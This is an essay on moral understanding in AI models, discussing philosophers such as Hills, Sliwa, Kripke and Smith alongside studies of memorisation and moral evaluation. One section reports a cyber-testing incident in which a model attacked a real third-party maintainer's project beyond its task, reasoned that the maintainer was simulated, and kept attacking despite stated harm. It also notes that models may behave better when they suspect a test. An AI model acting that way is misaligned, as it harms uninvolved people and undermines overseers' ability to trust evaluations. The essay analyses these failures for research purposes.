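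Plato's question about the gods therefore has a counterpart for AI developers, which is whether passing on a secret is wrong because the document forbids it, or the document forbids it because it is wrong. An assistant whose model made the wrongness depend on the document would conclude that passing on the secret would be fine if someone deleted the paragraph forbidding it.

A community's norms are also part of the answer. Newsrooms, hospitals and families have different customs about what counts as a secret, and an assistant that ignored these would misjudge what people had agreed to. But communities can be wrong, and they disagree with one another. Moral truth seems the right standard for understanding the value itself, but it has no answer key. A tester will probably mark answers against a document or the opinion of informed people, and the score will then measure understanding of that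 document or opinion. The confidentiality example avoids this problem only because it stipulates the right rule.

### Testing the documents

A document may also fail to provide a standard. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for contradictions and ambiguities in model specifications such as OpenAI's. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that Claude models express in real conversations, and had language models write requests in which the two values of a pair conflict. This produced over 300,000 varied requests, which they gave to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. A language model then rated how strongly each answer favoured or opposed each value, from 0 to 6.

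The answers differed substantially on more than 70,000 requests. In one that Zhang and colleagues describe, an internet provider serves both wealthy cities and poor rural areas, and the user asks whether it should charge the rural customers less. Claude Opus 4 argued for lower prices on grounds of fairness, while GPT-4.1 emphasised profitability.

Disagreement between different companies' models is weak evidence of a fault in any one document, because the companies do not train on the same document. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against the 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, using the majority vote of three language models to decide whether each reply complied. All five replies to the same request broke the spec in 1.1% of a random sample of requests, and in 5.1% of requests where the five models disagreed strongly. If five very different replies all break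 the spec, perhaps no reply could have complied with it.

Some failures involved conflicting principles. Under the Spec, a model should assume users have good intentions but also avoid giving out dangerous information. If someone asks for risky information that also has uses in research, either answering or refusing may break a principle.

In other cases, the wording was open to interpretation. The three judges agreed only moderately, with a score of 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. For example, one parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. One judge accepted the curriculum because it contained no falsehoods, and another rejected it because leaving out well-established theories was itself inaccurate.

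The researchers designed these requests to cause problems, so the percentages don't show how often the Spec fails in ordinary use. A "failure" could also be a reply that the judges found ambiguous, and five models from one company may share a fault unrelated to the Spec. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that differences in pre-training data and other parts of training may also have contributed to the disagreements. Still, anyone can read the specific conflicts they found.

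They describe conflicts like the one over research as logical inconsistencies. Whether this is right depends on the kind of principle involved. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an absolute principle determines what to do in every case it covers, so two absolute principles that conflict in a single case cannot both be true. Under a contributory principle, a feature only counts for or against an act. Two contributory principles can conflict and both be true, but they don't determine which feature matters more.

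Suppose a document contains a rule to pass on a secret if and only if the user consents, and another to reveal whatever would keep someone out of serious danger. The rules conflict in the four cases with danger but no consent. If both rules are absolute, any verdict in those cases breaks one of them, so no dependency model can fit the whole document. If both are contributory, two dependency models fit the document equally well, one that gives more weight to consent and one that gives more weight to danger.

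In either case, a tester who has only the document can mark just the other twelve cases. The consent rule and the correct rule both get all twelve right, so the tester cannot tell the third learner from the fourth. If two assistants disagreed about the remaining four cases, this would not show that either had misunderstood the document.

The document does not settle those four cases, but an assistant could still handle them well or badly. The fullest dependency model of the document would include the fact that they are unsettled. An assistant with this model could recognise the conflict between the two rules, whereas one without it might confidently apply whichever rule its training had reinforced more. After recognising the conflict, the assistant would have to consider the interests that the rules protect in order to decide what to do. If the document does not describe those interests,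 the assistant's knowledge of them will have to come mostly from pre-training.

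## The view that understanding is only reliable knowledge of right and wrong

Hills and Dellsén each describe something that a learner needs beyond knowing what is right and why, but other philosophers think this knowledge is enough. Riaz (2014), in *Moral understanding and knowledge*, argues that understanding why an action is wrong is the same as knowing why it is wrong. In Jane Austen's *Emma*, Emma mocks Miss Bates at a picnic, and Mr Knightley tells her that this was wrong because Miss Bates is poor, will probably become poorer, and has known Emma since Emma was a baby. According to Riaz, Mr Knightley understands why the joke was wrong because he knows that these facts make it wrong. In a philosophy seminar, he might also need to know why they make it wrong, but that would only be more knowledge.

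Hills tries to separate understanding from knowledge with a case of luck. A school hands out history textbooks full of errors, except for one. The pupil who happens to get the accurate copy reads that Stalin killed millions of people and concludes that he was evil. Hills thinks this pupil understands why Stalin was evil but doesn't know it, because she could easily have got one of the others. Riaz replies with a similar case from John Hawthorne, in which six children look up the capital of Austria in six books and only one book has it right. In Hawthorne's experience, people say that the child who read "Vienna" knows the answer. If so, the lucky pupil has knowledge as well as understanding.

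### Sliwa's case against Hills

Sliwa defines moral understanding as the ability to know right from wrong, and argues in *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong* that Hills's conception is too narrow. *Moral Understanding, Testimony, and Moral Exemplarity* (Croce, 2019) describes the example at the centre of the dispute. Julie is honest and kind, and does the right thing in every situation because she responds to what matters in it. But when someone asks her to explain herself, she shrugs and says "it's just the right thing to do", or perhaps that it would be unkind not to help. Sliwa thinks Julie has deep moral understanding and is merely bad at putting it into words. Some moral philosophers, by contrast, reason well about equality but fail to notice women being treated unfairly in front of them.

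Hills could reply that people want moral advisers who can explain their judgements, but Sliwa points out that Julie's friends can learn what to do by watching her. A better reply might be that Hills requires each ability only to some extent. "It would be unkind not to help" is already a reason, and Julie clearly reaches the right conclusion in new cases. In *Is moral understanding a kind of moral vision?*, Hills (2024) also calls it promising to identify moral understanding with moral perception, which would seem to fit Julie's case. The two sides still disagree about a version of Julie who could give no reason at all.

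They also disagree about what understanding a single moral claim involves. Suppose Emily, who teaches ethics, tells a first-year student that plagiarism is wrong because it is a form of stealing. Both now know why it is wrong. Emily also knows how someone can steal an idea and how plagiarism differs from breach of copyright, so she can rule out more rival explanations. In Sliwa's view, Emily understands more because she knows more, and she could bring the student up to her level with a long enough explanation.

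Croce objects that it is hard to say how much knowledge would be enough, and that the student might believe everything Emily said without seeing how it fits together. A patient can know from a doctor that acid reflux makes asthma worse and still not follow the doctor's explanation of how. Sliwa could answer that this patient doesn't yet know how reflux affects asthma, and so lacks some knowledge. But if the missing knowledge includes whatever the patient would need to work out new cases, Sliwa and Hills would test for much the same thing.

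Julie's case matters for AI because language models tend to have the opposite profile. They explain fluently, so a test that grades explanations would probably underrate Julie and overrate a model. But Sliwa's view doesn't support judging a system only by counting its correct verdicts. Julie acts rightly because she responds to the morally relevant features. A learner that kept secrets because they were medical would not be like her, even if every secret it encountered was medical.

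### When memorising helps

Machine learning offers a different reason to doubt that understanding is a separate achievement. By 2017, researchers had found that networks able to memorise even arbitrary labels could still do well on cases outside their training data, contrary to what the contrast between memorising and understanding suggests. Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) proposed that memorising might be necessary for doing well on new cases.

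Feldman counts a training case as memorised if the model gets it right after training on it, but probably would not have done so otherwise. As a formula, the degree of memorisation is

P(right on the case, after training on all cases) − P(right on the case, after training on all the others).

The argument depends on rare cases. Many datasets have a "long tail" of many unusual kinds of case that each appear only once or twice. When a learner meets such a case, it can't tell whether the case is a mistake in the data or its only example of a kind that will come up again. If the rare kinds together make up a substantial share of future cases, a learner that ignores them all will lose accuracy, so it does best to store them. *SoK* (2023), a review of the field, points out that the learner will also store some useless cases, because useful and useless cases look alike during training.

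*Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025) adds that memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and that it is unclear how far such results apply to more typical data. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) extends Feldman's idea, suggesting that memorising can also help a network handle new combinations of rare features.

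But Feldman's definition doesn't match the ordinary idea of learning by rote. Suppose we add a fifth training case to the confidentiality example, with danger, no consent, and "pass on" as the right verdict. One learner just stores it. Another, which had been following the consent rule, learns the right rule from it and now judges all four cases with danger and no consent correctly. Neither would have got the fifth case right without training on it, so both have memorised it in Feldman's sense, though the second has also learned that danger matters. Feldman showed that learning from single cases is useful, and some of that learning may be understanding.

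Ghosh, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Interplay between Memorization and Learning in Large Language Models*, wanted a measure that would separate the two in language models. They imagine an English speaker and a German speaker who both learn a German paragraph by heart. The English speaker relies more on memory, because the German speaker could have guessed many of the words. Their measure uses a model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts a text. Let L₀ be the lowest loss the model ever reaches on a text when it trains only on other texts, and L₁ its loss when it trains on that text too. Once L₁ falls below L₀, the degree of memorisation is

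(L₀ − L₁) / L₀.

Ghosh and colleagues trained 18 open models on artificial languages whose rules they knew exactly. By the time a model was at its best on new texts, it had typically begun to memorise some of the texts it was trained on. They conclude that a language model can't learn a language optimally without memorising. But when they trained less often on texts that the model had already learned, it memorised less and learned better, so their conclusion doesn't mean that the memorising helped.

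Wang, Jenkins and Wonnacott (2026), in *Generalization and Memorization along the Learning Trajectory of Neural Language Models*, studied whether models generalise or memorise first. They trained very small models on six-word strings from an invented grammar with 60 words. The information in a string, in bits, is −log₂ of the probability that the model gives it. A model that gave every word equal probability would need 6 × log₂ 60 ≈ 35.4 bits per string. The grammar allows two million strings, so a model that had learned only the grammar would need log₂ 2,000,000 ≈ 20.9 bits. Early in training, the number of bits per string fell towards 20.9 for both training strings and new ones. Much later, the largest model needed even fewer bits for the training strings but many more for the new ones, so by then memorising had damaged what it had learned of the grammar. Wang and colleagues contrast this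 with a proposal by Morris and colleagues that models memorise until they run out of capacity and only then generalise.

One network can both memorise and understand, and the balance can shift during training. So there may be no single answer to whether a model has memorised confidentiality or understood it. The model could have a good grasp of how consent affects confidentiality, but only a few memorised cases about danger.

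### Kripke's sceptic

Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein raises a more basic doubt, about whether a learner's past behaviour could ever make it true that it follows one rule rather than another. Suppose you have never added a number as large as 57. Someone asks you for 68 + 57, and you answer 125. A sceptic says the answer should be 5, because by "plus" you have always meant "quus":

x quus y = x + y, if x and y are both less than 57
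x quus y = 5, otherwise.

All your past answers fit both rules. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that the puzzle is about what fact about you makes it the case that you meant plus, not how you could know which rule you followed. The sceptic even grants you a perfect memory. You can't settle the matter by saying that you learned to add by counting two heaps of marbles together, because the sceptic can suggest that "count" also meant something odd for large heaps. A document that tells an assistant to respect consent has the same weakness, because the assistant's use of "consent" may match its developers' use only in the cases it has met.

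Some philosophers answer that you mean addition by "plus" because you are disposed to give the sum, even for numbers nobody has asked you about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) gives three objections. First, some numbers are too long to take in, so people have no dispositions about them. Simon Blackburn replies that a glass is disposed to break on a distant star even though it will never get there. But Paul Boghossian points out that the glass could do so without changing, whereas you might need a brain the size of the universe to add such numbers. Second, people can be disposed to make mistakes. If you always forgot to carry, you would say that 19 + 19 is 28, and on this view you would be correctly following some other rule. Third, dispositions concern what you *will* say, whereas what you mean by "plus" determines what you *should* say.

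This reply works better for a trained network than for a person. Once training ends, the network's parameters determine how probable each reply is for every input short enough to process, including inputs nobody will ever type. In the confidentiality example, its sixteen verdicts determine which rule its behaviour fits. The second and third objections still apply, since the network's dispositions don't determine which of its verdicts are mistakes. But developers don't need them to, because they judge the network by the norm they wanted it to learn. However, they can observe only a sample of its dispositions. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) argue that nothing in such a sample justifies assuming that the pattern continues outside the range it came from.

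A second reply appeals to simplicity. David Lewis argued that adding is a way of going on as before, while "quadding" means doing something different once the numbers get big. Critics object that people know what they mean without working out which rule would best explain their past answers. This objection doesn't affect the reply when it is applied to a network, because the network doesn't need to know what it means. The reply only requires that training tends to produce simple rules. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) cites a 2025 paper by Mingard and colleagues whose title states that deep neural networks have "an inbuilt Occam's razor". If this holds for language models, it would make the more bizarre rules that fit the confidentiality training set unlikely, but it would not favour the right rule over the medical rule, because the medical rule is simpler.

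Kripke's own answer, on behalf of Wittgenstein, is that a community says someone means addition by "plus" if their answers agree with its own often enough, and corrects them when they don't. *Asymmetric Communication* (2026) concludes that a machine can match the pattern of addition without following the rule, since following a rule requires a practice in which others can correct and justify what one does. Barman and colleagues make the narrower point that a model under test is checked only against a fixed record of people's past judgements. That seems too strict a description of commercial assistants, because developers correct them throughout post-training and can retrain them when users complain. In any case, as Barman and colleagues say, the practice determines which answers are correct but doesn't reveal what ability produces them.

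### The proposal to drop the concept

A developer persuaded by these arguments could stop asking whether a model understands a norm and ask only how often it gives the right verdict in each kind of situation. If the model did well in enough of them, saying that it also understands the norm would add nothing. *A Kripkensteinian Dispositionalism* makes a similar proposal about language, suggesting that we think of meaning in terms of how far speakers' dispositions agree and give up the idea of correct use.

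This proposal can draw on more than one score. Barman and colleagues gave models school mathematics problems, then asked them to write a general formula for one problem and apply it to another with the same structure. Two models from the Qwen3 family scored 91.6% and 90.2% when they solved the problems directly, but 86.9% and 72.0% when they had to use their own formulas on new problems. The models are well behind today's best, but the comparison shows that models with similar scores can differ greatly in how well they generalise. Someone who wanted to drop the concept of understanding could welcome this result, because a better test of generalisation found the difference.

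Nobody can test a model on situations that nobody has foreseen. If a model makes no mistakes in 3,000 randomly chosen cases, a tester can be about 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand cases of that kind. That confidence doesn't extend to other kinds of cases, such as dangerous situations if the 3,000 included none. The tester can add such situations once someone has thought of them. Developers can also keep measuring errors after release, but by then the assistant may have revealed a secret, which can't be undone.

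Sliwa's definition has the same difficulty, since an ability to know right from wrong has to be reliable over some range of situations, and the most important range includes situations nobody has met. Developers therefore need some indirect sign, before release, of how a model will behave in those new situations. In another of Barman and colleagues' experiments, the larger Qwen3 model had to add numbers by a rule the researchers supplied, writing out each step. With five-digit numbers it got 90 of 100 sums right, but it had carried out the rule correctly in only 24 of those 90. With 35-digit numbers it got just 39 right. A tester who checked the steps in the five-digit sums would have had a reason to doubt that the model's success would last, but the answers alone would have given little warning.

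## The view that understanding a value requires caring about it

Laura Callahan thinks that fully understanding moral reasons takes feelings and motivation that fit those reasons, as well as an intellectual grasp of them. On her view, someone who fully understands why betraying a confidence is wrong finds the idea unpleasant and is reluctant to do it. A con artist may know which secrets a victim wants kept, why they matter, and how things would differ if the victim agreed to share them. On the views discussed so far, the con artist could understand confidentiality as well as anyone, but Callahan would disagree.

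Callahan uses this account to explain why it seems odd to take moral claims on trust. A priest can pass on a verdict, and even the reasons for it, but not the reluctance. In *Moral Testimony and Re-Conceived Understanding*, Slome (2021) argues that Callahan's explanation fails. Even if Slome is right about testimony, the trickster seems to lack something that an honest person has.

### Deferring to a moral oracle

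Howell (2012), in *Google Morals, Virtue, and the Asymmetry of Deference*, imagines a phone app that answers every moral question correctly. Its users know it is reliable, so they can get moral knowledge from it as easily as they get directions from a map. Yet something seems wrong with a person who relies on it. Hills would say that this person doesn't understand why the answers are right.

Howell doesn't think this can be the whole problem, and gives the example of Urkel, who has mastered moral theory and can work out what any set of principles implies, but never finds that anything strikes him as wrong. So he asks the app whether it is bad to cause unnecessary pain and whether one should hang an innocent man to prevent a riot. Once he has the answers, he can explain and apply them as well as anyone, so he has all of Hills's abilities. Ursula is much like Sliwa's Julie, and she also has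 the right feelings about what she does. Howell finds something admirable in Ursula that Urkel lacks.

His explanation is that a virtue combines several things. Generous people give reliably, believe they should, and feel glad about it, and each of these strengthens the others. A belief taken from the app comes without the habit of giving or the gladness. Similarly, someone who learns from an expert that Verdi's *Aida* is a great opera may believe this but have no wish to hear it. A psychopath could use the app to learn that suffering is bad, and even become good at preventing it, while remaining indifferent to it.

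Kant seems to have thought that indifference need not matter. He describes a man so overcome by grief that he feels no sympathy for anyone but still helps others out of duty, and says that the man's action has genuine moral worth only then. Howell is willing to accept this about the action, but thinks the man falls short of the ideal, partly because people with the right feelings act well more reliably. That seems plausible, though feelings could also make it harder to act well. A person who feels the force of every consideration on both sides may hesitate over keeping a secret that a simpler person would just keep.

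Unlike Callahan, Howell doesn't count caring as part of understanding. He thinks Urkel understands but lacks something else. This part of their disagreement may be mostly about the word "understanding", since they agree that a person can have the intellectual part without the rest. An assistant that learned its norms from a developer's document is a little like Urkel. But it has also read about millions of people's reactions to particular cases, and it is hard to say whether this gives it anything like Ursula's responses.

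One of Howell's points applies whether or not a learner has feelings. A belief taken on trust tends to stay isolated from a person's other beliefs, so the person may not notice conflicts between them. It may also have little effect on what the person does.

### What experience teaches

Sliwa identifies moral understanding with the ability to know right from wrong. In *Moral Understanding as Knowing Right from Wrong*, she raises a different objection to the intellectual picture, arguing that Hills's list can't account for what people learn from their own experience. *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* (2025) defends the related claim that being wronged gives people a distinctive understanding of what makes such treatment wrong.

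A language model has read many accounts of broken confidences, but presumably no one has ever betrayed its confidence. Whether this limits its understanding depends on what people learn from the experience. People whose friends betray them may learn facts they hadn't expected, such as how long it takes to trust anyone again, but they can write these down and a model can learn them. They may also get better at recognising milder betrayals, and testers can check whether a model has this ability. But if the experience mainly teaches them what betrayal feels like, no test of a model's answers or conduct would reveal whether the model knows it.

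Sliwa's point doesn't imply that understanding requires caring. A person could learn from experience exactly how much betrayal hurts and use that knowledge to hurt someone else.

### The amoralist

Philosophers have long disagreed about how moral judgement relates to motivation. Internalists think that anyone who sincerely judges an act to be wrong has at least some motivation not to do it. Externalists think that motivation comes from a separate desire, such as a desire to do what is right, which most people happen to have. If internalists are right, an AI system that is completely indifferent to a norm hasn't made the moral judgements it seems to express.

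Michael Smith explains the difficulty with three claims that are each plausible but can't all be true: moral judgements are beliefs, moral judgements motivate people by themselves, and beliefs motivate people only in combination with a separate desire. Externalists reject the second claim. Some internalists reject the first and hold that moral judgements are more like desires than beliefs, and others reject the third.

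The test case is the amoralist, a person who makes the same moral judgements as everyone else but doesn't care about them at all. David Brink argues that we can easily imagine such a person, so motivation can't be part of moral judgement. A traditional reply, which goes back to R. M. Hare, is that amoralists use moral words in inverted commas, so when they call something wrong, they mean only that other people call it wrong. Brink answers that an amoralist might think other people are mistaken about what is wrong and still not care about what really is wrong.

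Smith defends internalism by comparing the amoralist to someone blind from birth who has a machine that lets them apply colour words correctly. People disagree about whether this person fully grasps what "red" means, and the fact that they always use the word correctly doesn't settle the disagreement. Smith argues that, in the same way, the amoralist's correct use of "wrong" doesn't show that they have made a moral judgement. The comparison applies at least as well to a language model, and it leaves open whether a model that uses "wrong" correctly fully grasps what it means.

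Depression is a problem for the simplest form of internalism. People with severe depression may sincerely judge that they ought to help a friend, yet feel no motivation to do so. Smith therefore claims only that moral judgement motivates people insofar as they are practically rational. This makes the view easier to defend, but an externalist can say that the amoralist is rational and has different desires.

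Smith's main argument against externalism concerns good people who change their minds about what is right. If an argument convinces such a person that they should vote for a different party, they normally become motivated to vote for it. An internalist can say that the new judgement brought the motivation with it, while an externalist has to say that the person already wanted to do whatever is right. Smith thinks the externalist explanation misdescribes good people, because they care directly about honesty and their friends' welfare, not only about rightness. Externalists such as Sigrún Svavarsdóttir reply that a person can care about both.

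Huckleberry Finn is the reverse of the amoralist. In Mark Twain's novel, he believes he ought not to help Jim escape from slavery, but helps him anyway. *The Phenomenal Appreciation of Reasons* asks why readers give Huck credit for this. One answer, from Nomy Arpaly, is that Huck responds to Jim's humanity even though he wouldn't describe it that way. If so, an examiner who only asked questions would underestimate Huck, as well as overestimating the amoralist.

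### Whether a norm governs what a model does

Nobody has a reliable way to tell whether a language model feels anything. Drawing on Callahan's view, researchers can still investigate whether a model's grasp of a norm governs what it does. The grasp governs conduct to the extent that the model acts differently because it recognises that the norm applies, even when this makes its task harder. Internalists and externalists can both apply this test without settling whether a model that fails it has made a moral judgement.

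We can add a fifth learner to the confidentiality example. When asked for a verdict, it applies the right rule in all 16 cases. But when a task needs the information, it passes the information on every time. Its actions match its verdicts in 12 of the 16 cases (75%), but only because the norm allows what the task requires in those cases. In the four cases with neither consent nor danger, where the norm and the task conflict, the learner acts against its own verdict every time.

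A tester should therefore measure consistency mainly in cases of conflict. Changing the facts also helps. All eight relevant changes alter this learner's stated verdict but not its actions.

### The replay of the Mythos 5 incident

Something similar happened in July 2026, while the UK AI Security Institute was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. It had access to the real internet, and its usual cyber safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, it took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations. In the worst of these, it tried to get malicious code into a software project whose maintainer was not involved in the test. In its reasoning, the model described the maintainer as simulated. UK AISI's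 *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) states that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident to test whether the model would have stopped if it had known that the maintainer was real. A model on a long task regularly condenses its work into a summary and continues from there. The researchers took a summary from just before the attack, removed wording that misleadingly described people as simulated, and added up to 16 clarifications that the maintainer was a real, unrelated person and that the internet was real. They then either asked the model direct questions or let it continue while another program simulated the results of its actions. They did the latter 25 times at each of nine levels of clarification, from none to 16.

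With about four of the clarifications, the model began to answer more often than not that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16, it continued the attack in every run. When the researchers then added a section that explicitly told it not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 runs.

Six of the seven models in the main comparison often continued the attack in circumstances where, when asked, they said it would harm real people. This result depends partly on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between what the models said and what they did was clear in just three models, all from Anthropic. The researchers also counted preparing for the attack as continuing it, so some of the counted runs did not end in an attempt.

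The researchers also tested eight models in 100 other simulated security exercises. Mythos 5 attempted to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, GPT-6 Astra in 32%, and the other six in 0% to 8%. These figures don't show how much each model's conduct depended on the norm. GPT-5.5 never attempted delivery, but its reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles. Claude Opus 5 attempted it in 1% of runs, and when it held back, it mainly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside its task. Counting only attacks would put GPT-5.5 slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5, although GPT-5.5 might attack more often if attacking were easier.

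### Stated values and chosen actions

Several studies have looked for a similar gap in more ordinary situations. *Mind the Value-Action Gap* (2025) compared models' stated values with the actions they chose in scenarios covering different cultures and social topics. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, GPT-3.5-turbo mostly scored below 0.25, and the best score, from GPT-4o-mini, was 0.653. Both models are very old, but Huang and colleagues, who studied requests for advice, found that more recent ones are also inconsistent.

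A low score doesn't necessarily show that a model is indifferent to its stated values. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han found that a small change in a prompt's format could often reverse a model's choice, so some of the mismatch may come from how researchers ask. People are inconsistent too, and *Can Finetuing LLMs on Small Human Samples Increase Heterogeneity* (2025) criticises the value-action study for not measuring human inconsistency.

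That paper makes its own comparison using a game in which an attacker chooses among targets that may be secured. It counts a gap between belief and choice whenever a player attacks the target that player considers most likely to be secured. A model without extra training did this almost every time. Training on data from human players cut the gap by more than half, even when the data came from only a quarter of one experimental group. So training can make a model's choices fit its stated beliefs much better. But the model learned to imitate people whose choices fit their beliefs, which need not make it care about anything.

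*The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studied an even simpler setting, in which a model moves around a grid. It examined whether bad moves came from false beliefs about the grid, the wrong preferences, or a failure to act on beliefs and preferences the model already had. In three of the failures it describes, the model correctly reported that a wall blocked its way and then walked into the wall. The model had nothing to gain from this, and it would be strange to say that it didn't care about walls. Part of the gap between what a model says and what it does may therefore come from a failure to act on its beliefs rather than from indifference.

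### Failing to understand and failing to care

The two main interpretations of what Mythos 5 did are that it didn't understand it was attacking a real person, and that it understood this but didn't care enough to stop.

In its reasoning, the model often described the maintainer as simulated, which gives some support to the first interpretation. If it believed this, its mistake was factual, like that of a learner that respects consent but wrongly thinks the user has agreed. It may also have failed to consider the question at all. The models that attacked in the replay reasoned explicitly about harm in 11% to 57% of their attacks, depending on the model.

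However, Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of bad argument that models gave when asked whether the maintainer was real, and all 15 supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. For example, Mythos 5 often inferred this from a project file containing instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many human developers use such files. It also argued that the exercise must have a solution, which assumed that attacking the maintainer was part of the exercise. Mythos 5 made these bad arguments more often than less capable Claude models did, so lack of ability is a poor explanation for them.

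Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training favoured conclusions that let the model finish its task, though they admit that the evidence for this is indirect. If they are right, the two interpretations overlap. A man who finds a wallet and persuades himself that nobody will miss it has made a factual mistake, but he probably made it because he didn't care enough about the owner to look for a name inside.

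The effect of the explicit instruction seems to me to be the strongest evidence for the second interpretation.

Sixteen statements about who would suffer did not change the model's conduct, but one instruction not to attack stopped it in 22 of 25 runs. The model was therefore able to stop, and it responded much more to a prohibition than to the facts that would justify one. The comparison is imperfect because the instruction also supplied the conclusion, while the model had to draw it from the statements.

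Whether this counts as a failure of understanding depends on the view. Hills and Dellsén could say the model understood why the attack was wrong, at least while it was answering questions. Callahan would say its understanding was incomplete. Dishaw would say the same, since the model resembles the hedge fund manager who planned to raise the price of a medicine.

Further experiments could test whether the model is honestly confused or believes whatever helps it complete the task. One is to ask the model about the maintainer during the task. Järviniemi and colleagues did this after every step of the 25 runs with all 16 clarifications, and Mythos 5 became more likely to say the maintainer was simulated as the task went on, though it had no good evidence for this. Researchers could also reverse the incentive by designing a task that the model can complete only if the other person is real. An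 honestly confused model should make the same mistakes as before, while a model that believes whatever helps it complete the task should now accept the evidence that the person is real.

Another experiment would be to offer the model an equally effective but harmless route. If it chose that route more often after learning that the maintainer was real, it would be giving some weight to harm, even if it usually gave the task more weight. If it stopped attacking whenever it had to write down who would be affected before each step, its failure would look more like that of the model that walked into walls than that of the amoralist.

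All of these experiments are harder to interpret if the model suspects a test. Claude Opus 5.5 never continued the attack in the replay, but its reasoning also showed more awareness that someone might be testing its alignment. In the 100 other exercises, Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs, and later Claude models raised it much more often. The later models may behave better because they give more weight to the people they could harm, or because they are better at recognising when researchers are watching.

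## Whether tests of answers can tell understanding from imitation

A model may behave better than it otherwise would because it recognises a test, or do well without understanding the subject because it has read the test or thousands of similar ones. Haas, Bridgers and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities (2026) address the second problem in *A roadmap for evaluating moral competence in large language models*, published in Nature. They distinguish moral performance, which is producing morally appropriate outputs, from moral competence, which is producing them because of the morally relevant considerations. In the confidentiality example, the learner that withholds anything medical performs perfectly on its training cases but has no moral competence.

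Haas and colleagues call the main difficulty the facsimile problem, which *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* summarises as the difficulty of telling whether a model is reasoning about a moral problem or reproducing patterns from its training data. Tests written for people are a poor way to find out, because models have already been trained on those tests and the commentary on them, according to UAB Reporter (2026), the news site of co-author Joshua May's university.

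One remedy is to invent cases in which the familiar answer is wrong. Suppose a man is infertile, and his father donates sperm so that the man and his wife can have a baby. The man will raise a child who is biologically his half-sibling. The story resembles the stories about incest in a model's training data, which often come with condemnation, but no blood relatives have sex or conceive a child together. A model that objected to incest here would be responding to the resemblance. It would still be reasonable for the model to raise the question of how the child might feel about having a grandfather who is also a biological father. Such cases work best before they are published, because later models may train on them, so testers need a steady supply of new ones.

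Haas and colleagues also want testers to vary the details of each case, both those that matter morally and those that do not. Lying to a spouse is usually wrong but may be fine if the lie protects a surprise party, while telling it on a Monday rather than a Tuesday makes no difference. They also want testers to ask each question in several formats. UAB Reporter quotes the paper on a study in which models sometimes gave opposite answers to the same question, depending on whether they had to pick an option or write a brief reply.

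### Changes of wording

Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, showed that a model's moral preferences can depend on how the options are labelled. They re-examined a study by Kazuhiro Takemoto that gave language models the dilemmas of the Moral Machine, an experiment about whom a self-driving car should spare when its brakes fail. Takemoto had concluded that most of the models shared some human preferences, such as saving people rather than pets. Oh and Demberg first reproduced the results for one model, Llama 2, with 50,000 dilemmas. When they then changed the labels of the two options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)", the model's preferences often reversed.

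Oh and Demberg also found a flaw in the original dilemmas. Some kinds of people appeared more often under one label than under the other, so a model biased toward the label "Case 1" would seem to prefer saving some kinds of people over others. When they balanced the labels, some apparent preferences disappeared and the models chose more or less at random. The same models were accurate in cases that involved no dilemma, however the question was worded.

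These models are very old, but the problem extends beyond labels. In *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) slightly reworded 30 moral scenarios from earlier research. Ratings from the language models they tested then matched people's significantly less well, though the size of the drop varied by model. We would expect such a drop if some of the original agreement came from the models having read the scenarios.

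A model that changes its verdict when only the labels change is not reliably following any norm. Passing such a test shows much less, because a bad rule can also ignore wording, and all four learners in the confidentiality example ignore it.

### Finding what matters

Published test cases also make it easier for a model to identify the important facts. The writer of a moral dilemma usually leaves out irrelevant details, uses words like "steal" that signal what is at stake, and ends with a question about what to do. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do as well when nobody has picked out the important facts for them.

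They began with 12 published cases. Six models and a group of people without philosophical training had to identify the morally relevant features of each case, weigh them, say why they mattered, reach a conclusion and say what further information would help. Another 590 people then compared pairs of answers without being asked to judge whether the verdict was correct. The researchers turned these comparisons into a score β for each system, with the untrained group's score fixed at 0. The probability that a judge prefers system i to system j is

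1 / (1 + e^−(βᵢ − βⱼ)).

Four of the six models beat the untrained group at identifying relevant features. GPT-4o scored highest, at 0.33, which means judges would prefer its answer about 58% of the time. No model did significantly worse than the untrained group on any of the five tasks.

The second experiment used 12 new cases that mixed the relevant facts with irrelevant ones and avoided morally loaded language. Three models now did significantly worse than the untrained group at identifying what mattered. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score fell from 0.14 to −0.35, equivalent to a drop from winning about 53% of comparisons to 41%. The equivalent win rates for Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek's model were about 45% and 47%. The other three models did about as well as the untrained group. All six also did about as well as that group at giving reasons and drawing conclusions, which suggests that the main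 difficulty was noticing the relevant facts.

Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary benchmarks may substantially overestimate models' moral reasoning. Their experiment gives some support to this, but the new cases were not in the models' training data and also contained distracting details, and either difference could explain why the models did worse on them. A better design would also test the published cases with distracting details added and the new cases with those details removed.

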